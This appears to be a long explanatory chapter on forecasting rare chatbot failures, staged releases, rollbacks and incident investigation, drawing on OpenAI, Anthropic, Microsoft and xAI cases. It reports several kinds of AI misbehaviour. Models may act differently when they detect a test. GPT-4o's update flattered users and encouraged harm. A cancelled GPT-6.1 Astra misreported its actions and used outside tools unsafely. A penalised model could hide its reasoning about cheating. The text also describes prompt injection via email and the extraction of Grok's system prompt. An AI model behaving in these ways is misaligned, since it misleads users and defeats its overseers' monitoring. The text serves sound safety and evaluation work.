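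Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model's failure rate was 0.0%, so the test could not detect a change in either direction. In five of the 13 cases only one method was right, and each time it was the simulation. If the methods were equally good, the simulation would be the right one all five times in only about one of 32 tries, so this is fairly good evidence that the simulation is better, though the number of cases is small.

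The assumption that a new model will fail as often as the old one is a harder baseline to beat. The simulation predicted better than this baseline for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage on the measure they had chosen in advance. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation did better on eight. These large changes matter most, but nobody can identify them before release, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

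The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the users and the model are the same, any gap between the failure rate in the replay and the rate in real use must come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this gap. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the system that serves users. They have since corrected this.

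Until later forecasts confirm the improvement, a team should treat a large predicted rise as a reason to investigate. A predicted fall is weaker evidence and doesn't justify dropping a safeguard.

### The failure the audit would have caught

The forecast that was off by a factor of 21 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation and then acts as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found the behavior without having been set up to look for it.

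OpenAI's announcement says at one point that the method found calculator hacking "before release", but the test was done after GPT-5.1 had reached the public with the fault. The result shows that the audit would have caught the fault if it had been run before release. Calculator hacking was also easy to find, since it was the most common misbehaviour of its type in any of the releases. Finding one common fault is weak evidence of how well the audit finds uncommon ones.

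An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had calculated in advance that a fault occurring once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in a sample that size, and almost certainly at least ten times. They assumed that the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times. If so, any new fault is probably rarer than one in 35,000. At 100 million messages a day, such a fault could still occur almost 2,900 times a day.

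### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". If it changes the model's replies, even a very large test will give the wrong failure rate.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

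A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for good behaviour in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions). The model that graded the reasoning also judged that such thoughts influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more in the scheming tests than in simulated conversations.

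This comparison did not include conventional tests of bias and harmful output, but many of them look like exams, so a current model would probably recognise them as tests. A model is less likely to recognise OpenAI's challenging prompts because they come from real conversations.

The simulation also had an advantage here because GPT-5.2 had written all the earlier replies in the conversations it was continuing. An unreleased model has to continue conversations that contain an older model's replies, and a capable one might notice the difference in style.

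### Public conversations instead of private logs

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its logs. To see what outsiders could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to the publication of their anonymised chats in return for free access to ChatGPT.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

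Outside auditors also usually lack access to a model's raw reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception, because companies rarely publish it. Without it, the average error for deceptive behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

A buyer can therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly whether a fault affects one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but the estimate is too crude for choosing between two similar models. It may also be more accurate for ChatGPT than for other companies' chatbots, because WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users.

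### What a replay cannot forecast

OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. A chatbot with 100 million messages a day would produce 500 such failures daily. That many rude remarks might be tolerable, but 500 replies encouraging suicide would not be, so the gravest failures need red-teaming even if the forecast looks good. Replaying more conversations helps, but even a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million messages.

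A new feature has no past traffic to replay, and a company building its first chatbot has no chat logs. Before Bing Chat existed, for example, Microsoft had no conversations with it to replay, and its search logs would have been a poor substitute.

Chatbots that use tools pose a related problem, because replaying a past user's request for a password reset must not send a real one. OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tool's response. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses. When a model was then given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)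 includes a forecast from internal coding sessions.

Users may also behave differently once the new model arrives. They might try harder tasks, confide in a warmer chatbot more often or organise an attack, as Tay's users did. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. The researchers concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

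Long conversations are especially hard to test by replay because the older model wrote every earlier reply, even in a 40-turn chat, and the new model writes only the last. Bing Chat's own earlier replies made its later ones more hostile, so replaying a calmer model's conversations could have missed the problem. The researchers tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

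The simulation also excludes temporary chats, which people may use for the subjects they least want stored. None of the 20 categories covers privacy failures or worse service for one group. A team would have to add paired prompts to the replay to detect unequal treatment.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Deployment simulation counts failures that occur in a sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to forecast failures that have not occurred yet. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

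The researchers assume that a prompt which has produced only safe replies still has some small chance of producing a harmful one. They estimate this chance for every prompt in a sample. The highest chance tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so they plot the ten highest values on suitable scales, fit a line through them, and extend it to estimate the highest chance among a much larger number of prompts.

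For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of a harmful reply, and that one prompt in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. A tenfold increase in sample size has reduced the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will reduce it again by a quarter, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful reply about 2% of the time, although no prompt in the original sample came close to that rate.

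Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

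A factor of ten is much less precise than OpenAI's 1.5, but OpenAI forecast the share of all replies that would be bad, while Jones and colleagues mainly forecast how dangerous the single worst prompt would be. A developer can use both methods by replaying real conversations to estimate common failures, then extrapolating from the most dangerous of those conversations.

The second step may require hundreds of replies to estimate the risk of one prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by altering a copy of the model so that it fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method gave accurate estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has but a company renting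 the model usually does not.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A team would need a sample of 100,000 prompts to cover a day of 100 million messages within that range. Each forecast depends on only ten of the sampled prompts, so an unlucky sample can shift it considerably.

The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the sample. A sample of ordinary messages to Tay could have helped Microsoft estimate how often ordinary users would get an abusive tweet, but not predict how Tay would respond to a crowd of hostile users.

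## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

Tests and forecasts miss some failures, so a careful company releases a new version to a few people before releasing it to everyone. In a staged release, the audience grows in steps, and someone decides before each step whether to continue. If the chatbot turns out to be abusive or to leak data, fewer people will have encountered the problem, and the company can return them to the previous version (a rollback).

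### The procedure

The next version of a chatbot that handles 100 million messages a day might go through the steps below. The numbers and limits are only illustrations.

| Stage | Messages a day | What it is good at finding | Example of a reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10,000 | Broken tools, a changed tone | Several experienced testers find the replies odd |
| Invited testers | 50,000 | Uses and subjects the staff did not think of | One reply that encourages self-harm |
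| 1% of users | 1 million | Failures in ordinary use | Clearly more harassment than in the old version |
| 10% of users, then everyone | 10 million, then 100 million | Rare failures | The same limits as before |

A stopping rule states which results will halt the release. The team should write it before the stage starts, because people find reasons to explain away bad results once a launch date is public. The threshold has to depend on the type of failure. A single reply that shows a stranger's address is enough to halt the release. For rude replies, the team has to compare the new version's rate with the old version's, because the old version is sometimes rude too. The rule also needs to set a minimum length for each stage and name a person who can halt the release even when others object.

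The team should also rehearse the rollback by moving a small group back to the old version and checking that accounts, saved conversations and connected tools still work. The rollback has to restore the old system prompt and filters along with the old model, because a change to any of them may have caused the problem. It affects only future replies and cannot take back a private message that a stranger has read or an email that an agent has sent.

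### From GPT-2 to the gradient of release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing a larger model at each stage rather than giving more users access to the same one. It published the smallest of four versions in February and held back the others, fearing that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that two larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out nine months after the first. In the meantime, four outside research groups studied GPT-2, one of them for bias, while OpenAI watched public forums for misuse. It found people discussing misuse but very little sign that anyone was doing it. The delay gave OpenAI only limited control, because a group of students published a similar model of their own and OpenAI could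 not recall a version that people had downloaded.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that a developer would cut them off for publishing unflattering results.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. The time between stages lets developers watch for malicious users and study possible harms. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Stability AI planned such an interval for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It opened a hosted version first, but the model itself leaked 12 days later.

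A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can also stage a release by giving the new version to 1% of users at first, and it can withdraw that version the next day.

### Staged releases in 2026

The most prominent staged releases of 2026 came from worries about hacking, not about bias, abuse or privacy. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected companies because it could exploit security flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). OpenAI began with a limited release of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request and planned two more weeks of testing by people before the launch (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it would keep testing with partners during this preview. It set the wider release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026).

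OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In August it expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes an evaluation, before the first stage, of the model's alignment (whether it keeps to the goals and limits people set for it), which can block even internal use. On 3 September a limited set of organisations got Astra, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It also runs monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task midway, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

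OpenAI released Astra to businesses first so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That is a sensible reason for a stage, but such a stage will not reveal much about bias or harmful output, because a company's security staff are unlikely to ask the chatbot what a lonely teenager would ask. OpenAI gave no number of failures that would halt the rollout in its two posts about Astra's safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has a stopping rule of the kind described above.

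### How long a stage has to last

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 messages and the 1% stage carries one million messages a day, so about ten failures occur each day. If users and monitors together notice 5% of them, the company learns of 0.5 failures a day on average. When rare events happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the average number, so the chance of a day with no noticed failures is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A team that expanded the release after one such day would probably miss the fault, and the full release would produce 1,000 of these failures a day.

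After six days, an average of three failures have been noticed, and the chance that none have been noticed falls to about 5%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. About 60 failures have occurred by then. These do real harm, but they are far fewer than the 1,000 that a full release would cause on its first day. If the stopping rule requires three separate reports before anyone acts, the stage needs about 13 days for a 95% chance of collecting them.

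The team could shorten the stage by adding users, but that would expose more people to the fault. Better detection would shorten it without doing so. If automatic graders and user reports caught half of all failures instead of 5%, the company would notice an average of five a day and miss every failure on less than one day in 100.

The 5% is an assumption, because there is no good public figure for the share of harmful replies that chatbot companies notice. The nearest evidence is in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automatic monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

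Few of these incidents were chatbot failures in the sense used here. Of the severe ones the researchers studied closely, 49.8% were degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid output, which covers poor replies and faulty content filters. Almost half of the services were still in development or preview, so their monitoring may have improved since. Sidhu and colleagues reasonably cite the 38.3% as a sign of gaps in automatic monitoring, but it is a share of detected incidents only and can't be used to estimate how many went undetected.

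Chen and colleagues note that users often identified invalid output themselves, which is a good reason for a release team to put a report button beside every reply and have somebody read the reports daily. Halting the release at every automatic alarm would be too strict, because 11.0% of the incidents raised by monitors were false alarms. A person should quickly check each alarm before the release is halted.

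### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. A news story or school holiday affects both groups, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the new version is the cause.

The method works well for common events, such as a user returning the next day, but rare failures need far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one failure in 100,000 replies to two, each group needs about 2.4 million replies, even if the company catches every failure. If it catches 5% of them, each group needs about 47 million. At one million replies a day per group, the test would take less than three days in the first case and almost seven weeks in the second.

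The result also depends on what the company counts. If a chatbot tells a man that his reckless business plan is brilliant, he may click thumbs-up and come back the next day, and a company that counts ratings and return visits would then record the failure as a success.

### The GPT-4o flattery update

Something like this happened to OpenAI in April 2025. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and the company had changed the model's personality and helpfulness several times since launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next update in unusual detail.

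During post-training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score highly more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings favoured agreeable replies.

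OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs without users, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured either. It weighed the good test results against the testers' vague warning and released the update.

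The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the update won its A/B test because users came back more often, and that management approved it to favour engagement even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts conflict on how precise the warning was, which affects how much blame the managers deserve, but in both, OpenAI gave the measurements more weight than its staff's concerns.

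Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, considers this the company's biggest mistake. The newsletter Interconnects is more forgiving, because a release team may have hundreds of signals to check, odd models are common, and it feels risky to trust a tester's impression over the other scores. That is a real difficulty, but instead of launching or cancelling, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong and spent a few days writing prompts to measure it. A stopping rule can require this whenever experienced testers are uneasy.

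The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

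By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night, which removed much of the problem, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. This fits the quick improvement from a new prompt. The Decoder reports that the restored version, from March, also had sycophancy problems.

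### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. The best evidence that it meant this is its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before the planned release. The model was less lazy than its predecessor but did worse on deception and on asking for permission. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Because the promise named deception, the cancellation counts as keeping it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would block a launch over flattery, because flattery, unlike unauthorised action, pleases users.

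OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It has since forecast how often its models encourage emotional reliance, a closely related problem, but its forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low.

OpenAI only partly kept its promise to announce small updates. Its April 2025 note on the flattering version mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model better at guiding conversations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are now more specific. In March 2026, for example, the company announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI had also promised to list known limitations with each update. It did so for a voice update in June 2025, but its notes on the Instant updates of February, March and May 2026 list none.

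The promise of an optional "alpha" test for interested users is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI planned it only "in some cases". Astra's alpha testers were a small group doing advanced security work, so they could not replace a varied group of ordinary users talking about their lives.

### What stages cannot catch

Some harm develops too slowly to show up in a release stage that lasts a few days. A person who comes to depend on a chatbot over three months will look like a satisfied customer in the first week. OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. There were also warnings before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails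 from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Those people were using the kind of version that serves as the baseline when an A/B test evaluates an update. If the baseline and the update share a fault, the test cannot reveal it, because the fault produces no difference between the groups.

A company can partly make up for this by following a group of consenting users for several months and reading complaints about the version already in use, but neither can be done in the days before a launch.

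Users also cannot report a bias they cannot see, such as shorter advice for people who write in a dialect. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a company's own monitoring may miss harms with scattered effects, so that they come to light only if the people affected report them. Neither monitoring nor user reports reliably catch subtle bias, so testing with paired prompts has to continue during the rollout.

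Attackers tend to arrive when a product gets publicity. Invited testers know that the company can withdraw their access, and few outsiders attack a product they have not heard of. Solaiman and colleagues attributed online talk of misusing GPT-2 to the media attention at its launch, and the talk had declined by mid-May 2019. Microsoft would therefore have learned little from a quiet early stage about the crowd that attacked Tay. Publicity can also come during a limited release, as it did for Bing Chat. Journalists found its worst behaviour while most people were still waiting for access. The stopping rule should stay in force after the last stage, with extra staff on duty in the days after the announcement.

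Releasing in stages doesn't help when a change skips the stages. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question at two of its settings, because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally reduced a third setting, Extended, as well, and did not restore it until 4 February. Shorter thinking is a mild fault, but a similar mistake could weaken a filter. At xAI, changes to Grok's prompt and code led to some of the chatbot's worst failures. A company can prevent some of this by putting every change to a prompt, filter or setting through at least a short version of the same stages, and by alerting staff automatically when the running settings differ from the approved ones.

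### The case for releasing quickly

OpenAI argues that its tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. The flattery update supports this. The model had passed the company's tests but was plainly misbehaving within two days of its release to all users, and running the same tests for more weeks would have produced the same good scores.

A rollback can also be quick. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automatic monitors detected that its content filters were flagging more replies. Delaying a release also harms users when the new version is safer. For example, each extra week of testing before OpenAI's October 2025 update would have left people in distress with a model that, by the company's own figures, gave them worse answers.

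These are good arguments for getting a chatbot into real use early, but that doesn't require releasing it to everybody at once. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 was five million people, surely enough to produce many complaints about flattery. A full release would reveal a common fault only slightly sooner and expose 100 times as many people to it.

A fast release is easiest to justify when people will notice a fault and the company can undo it. A change to a chatbot's tone usually meets both conditions. Emotional dependence is hard to notice, and a leaked conversation is impossible to undo, so a new memory feature or an agent with access to email should spend longer at each stage than an update to the chatbot's style.

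## Fixing a failure so that it does not return

A rollback ends a failure without removing its cause, so the same fault can return with a later update, especially if the team has not changed the process that allowed it. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the best-known recent example. It failed publicly four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and the repair announced after one failure usually did little to prevent the next.

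### What to do after a failure

The first job is to contain the failure by withdrawing the update or switching off the feature involved. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the chatbot answers 100 million messages a day, each hour of delay adds about 417 harmful replies. If the chatbot posts in public, as Grok does on X, the company also has to delete the harmful posts.

The company should save the evidence before it deletes or changes anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends three kinds of evidence: logs of what the system did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. For a chatbot, that means the whole conversation, the model version, the system prompt, the filter settings and any web pages or posts it fetched. A screenshot of the reply is not enough, because investigators need the same version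 and settings to reproduce the fault. The logs contain users' messages, so the company should limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

The next step is to find the causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which fall into three types. System factors are choices the developer made in advance, such as the training data, the system prompt and the code around the model. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the model received in the particular case. Cognitive errors are the model's mistakes in interpreting its input, making a decision or carrying it out.

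When hidden instructions in an email make an assistant leak private data, poor screening of incoming text is a system factor, and the malicious email is a contextual factor. The model's cognitive error is treating the instructions as if they came from its user. Each cause suggests a different repair, and the company may need more than one.

These categories do not directly cover management. A method used in aviation, which Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, also examines supervision and the whole organisation. Investigators of a chatbot failure should ask who approved the change, which test should have caught the fault, and why nobody stopped it sooner.

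A team can test a suspected technical cause by changing one part at a time. If, with the same model and questions, the new system prompt produces 40 insults in 1,000 replies and the old one produces one, the new prompt is almost certainly the cause. Sometimes changes are harmful only in combination, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o's flattery. With three changes, the team can test all eight combinations.

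A repair should remove the cause of a failure, not just the symptom. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. This leaves the company worse off because it loses the evidence of the problem. A word filter can have a similar effect if it blocks one slur but leaves the bias that produced it.

The team then turns the failure into a regression test, which it reruns on every later version. A single rerun is not enough, because a chatbot that still fails in 4% of replies will pass it 96% of the time. By the rule of three, the team needs about 75 clean replies to rule out a failure rate above 4% with 95% confidence, and 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. The test should also include new wordings, since a repair may work only for the wording originally reported.

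A public account should say when the failure began and ended, how many people it affected, what caused it, why the tests missed it and what has changed. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is fuller than most. The company should also set a date, perhaps three months later, to rerun the regression test on the live product and check that every promised measure is in place. This follow-up is easy to skip because press attention has faded by then.

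### What organisations are reported to do

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations respond to AI incidents. They used 9,705 entries from three public collections: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository and 7,027 from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. One news article represented each entry.

The language model GPT-5-mini listed the actions that each article described as responses to the incident. It found no responses in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. It then gave each of the other articles up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response. Twenty-three of these came from an existing taxonomy by MIT researchers, which covers measures that organisations can plan in advance. Popchanovska and colleagues added the other nine, including lawsuits, compensation and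 denial, after reading what the model had found. The final set contained 6,893 classified entries and 23,994 labels.

The most common label was incident investigation. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the three collections. An entry can count in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
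| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

The low figure for denial is the least reliable. Journalists report explicit denials but rarely write about a company that stays silent, so Popchanovska and colleagues think the true share is higher. The figure for legal action is probably too high, because lawsuits are public and retraining a model usually is not.

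The labels also depend heavily on judgement. Two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81. The model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's matched each other, but all three worked from the category names without definitions. Some labels are plainly wrong. An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer received a "restriction" label because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended a different tool.

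More importantly, the study counts announcements as well as completed actions, so it cannot show which responses work. For example, CNET, a technology news site, told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Finding out what works requires following one company through several failures, which Grok's record makes possible.

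### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users got Grok to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. The harm was small, but one employee had been able to change Grok's answers for all users.

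On 14 May, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, and it continued for part of that day. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In a statement that Ezell and colleagues quote, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

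This was essentially the February failure again. xAI said someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. A rule that one person can bypass is much weaker than software that blocks a new prompt until a second person approves it.

xAI promised three repairs. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. These were sensible measures against another secret change. xAI could also have added a simple regression test: after every change to the prompt, send Grok 1,000 ordinary questions about sport, cooking and so on, and search the replies for South Africa. The May fault would have failed it within minutes.

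### Sixteen hours in July

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked users with traditionally Jewish surnames. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* dates the failure to 8 July 2025 and lists 34 reports of it. Four days earlier, Musk had announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

xAI's explanation changed during the week. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a more detailed account. It said that an update late on 7 July had reactivated old code, which stayed active for 16 hours. The code contained instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. Grok therefore echoed extremist posts. xAI said that the language model itself was not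 at fault, and that it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the old instructions were a system factor, the extremist posts were a contextual factor, and the cognitive error was treating a post's tone as a reason to adopt its views. Tay had copied hostile users in a similar way nine years earlier.

Outsiders could compare this account with Grok's prompt, which xAI had published as part of the fix it promised in May. By 6 July, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line on 8 July, during the scandal.

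The timing mostly supports xAI's account. The worst posts appeared during the 16 hours, at least a day after the new line was added to the prompt. An instruction to make well-substantiated claims also does not amount to permission to praise Hitler.

But the old code does not explain everything. On 6 July, before the 16 hours began, reporters had already noticed Grok's remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood. xAI also deleted the public line, which suggests that the company thought the line might be contributing. Variety, as excerpted in the AI Incident Database, reports Musk as saying that the changes meant to make Grok less politically correct had made it too eager to please, but the words it quotes from him do not fully support this.

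The old code most likely made a bad tendency much worse. xAI had written both the old code and the public line, and both pushed Grok in the same direction. The company could have settled the question by running the same posts through four versions of Grok, with and without the old code and with and without the public line, but its account included no such comparison.

The May repairs helped outsiders understand this failure but did not prevent it. The instructions that xAI blamed were in code outside the published prompt, so nobody could have found them on GitHub. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, which suggests that a review either approved it or did not cover that code. The failure lasted 16 hours, so the monitoring team, if it was working, did not stop it quickly.

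A privacy failure followed in August, when Grok conversations turned up in search engines, but it had a separate cause in the share button.

### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and Grok published the results on X. Users needed a picture and a few words to digitally undress women and children or place them in sexual positions, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

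The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is too definite, because the group extrapolated from a sample, and a sexualised picture of a child does not meet the legal definition of abuse material in every country. The failure would be no less serious if the estimate were thousands too high or too low.

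X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users were responsible for their requests, but X had provided the tool that made the pictures. On 7 January Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and minors, as Jaruszewski reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026).

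On 9 January X limited image requests on the platform to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but subscribers still could. On 14 January it said it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Even if that was true, his statement did not cover images of children in underwear or bikinis, which could be among the 23,000.

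X also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, in a statement reproduced in Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*. The number of sexualised images on Grok's public account fell. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot in two rounds in the second half of January, using photographs of themselves and colleagues. In both rounds, however, most of their prompts still produced sexualised images, even when they said that the person pictured had not consented. The fix apparently worked better on the public account than on other ways of using the chatbot.

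A regression test for this failure therefore has to cover every way to reach the image tool: posts on X, the separate app and the website. Testers can use pictures of consenting adult colleagues. They should not try to produce sexual images of children, which is a crime in many countries. As a necessary first step, they can check whether the tool refuses milder edits of adults.

The table compares the four failures.

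| Failure | Duration | Cause, according to the company | Repair | Effect on the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt protecting Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Unclear; ended after users found it | One employee's unapproved change | Removed the line | None; another unapproved change followed |
| "White genocide" answers, May 2025 | Part of a day | Unauthorised prompt change | Published prompts, review, monitoring | Helped outsiders investigate |
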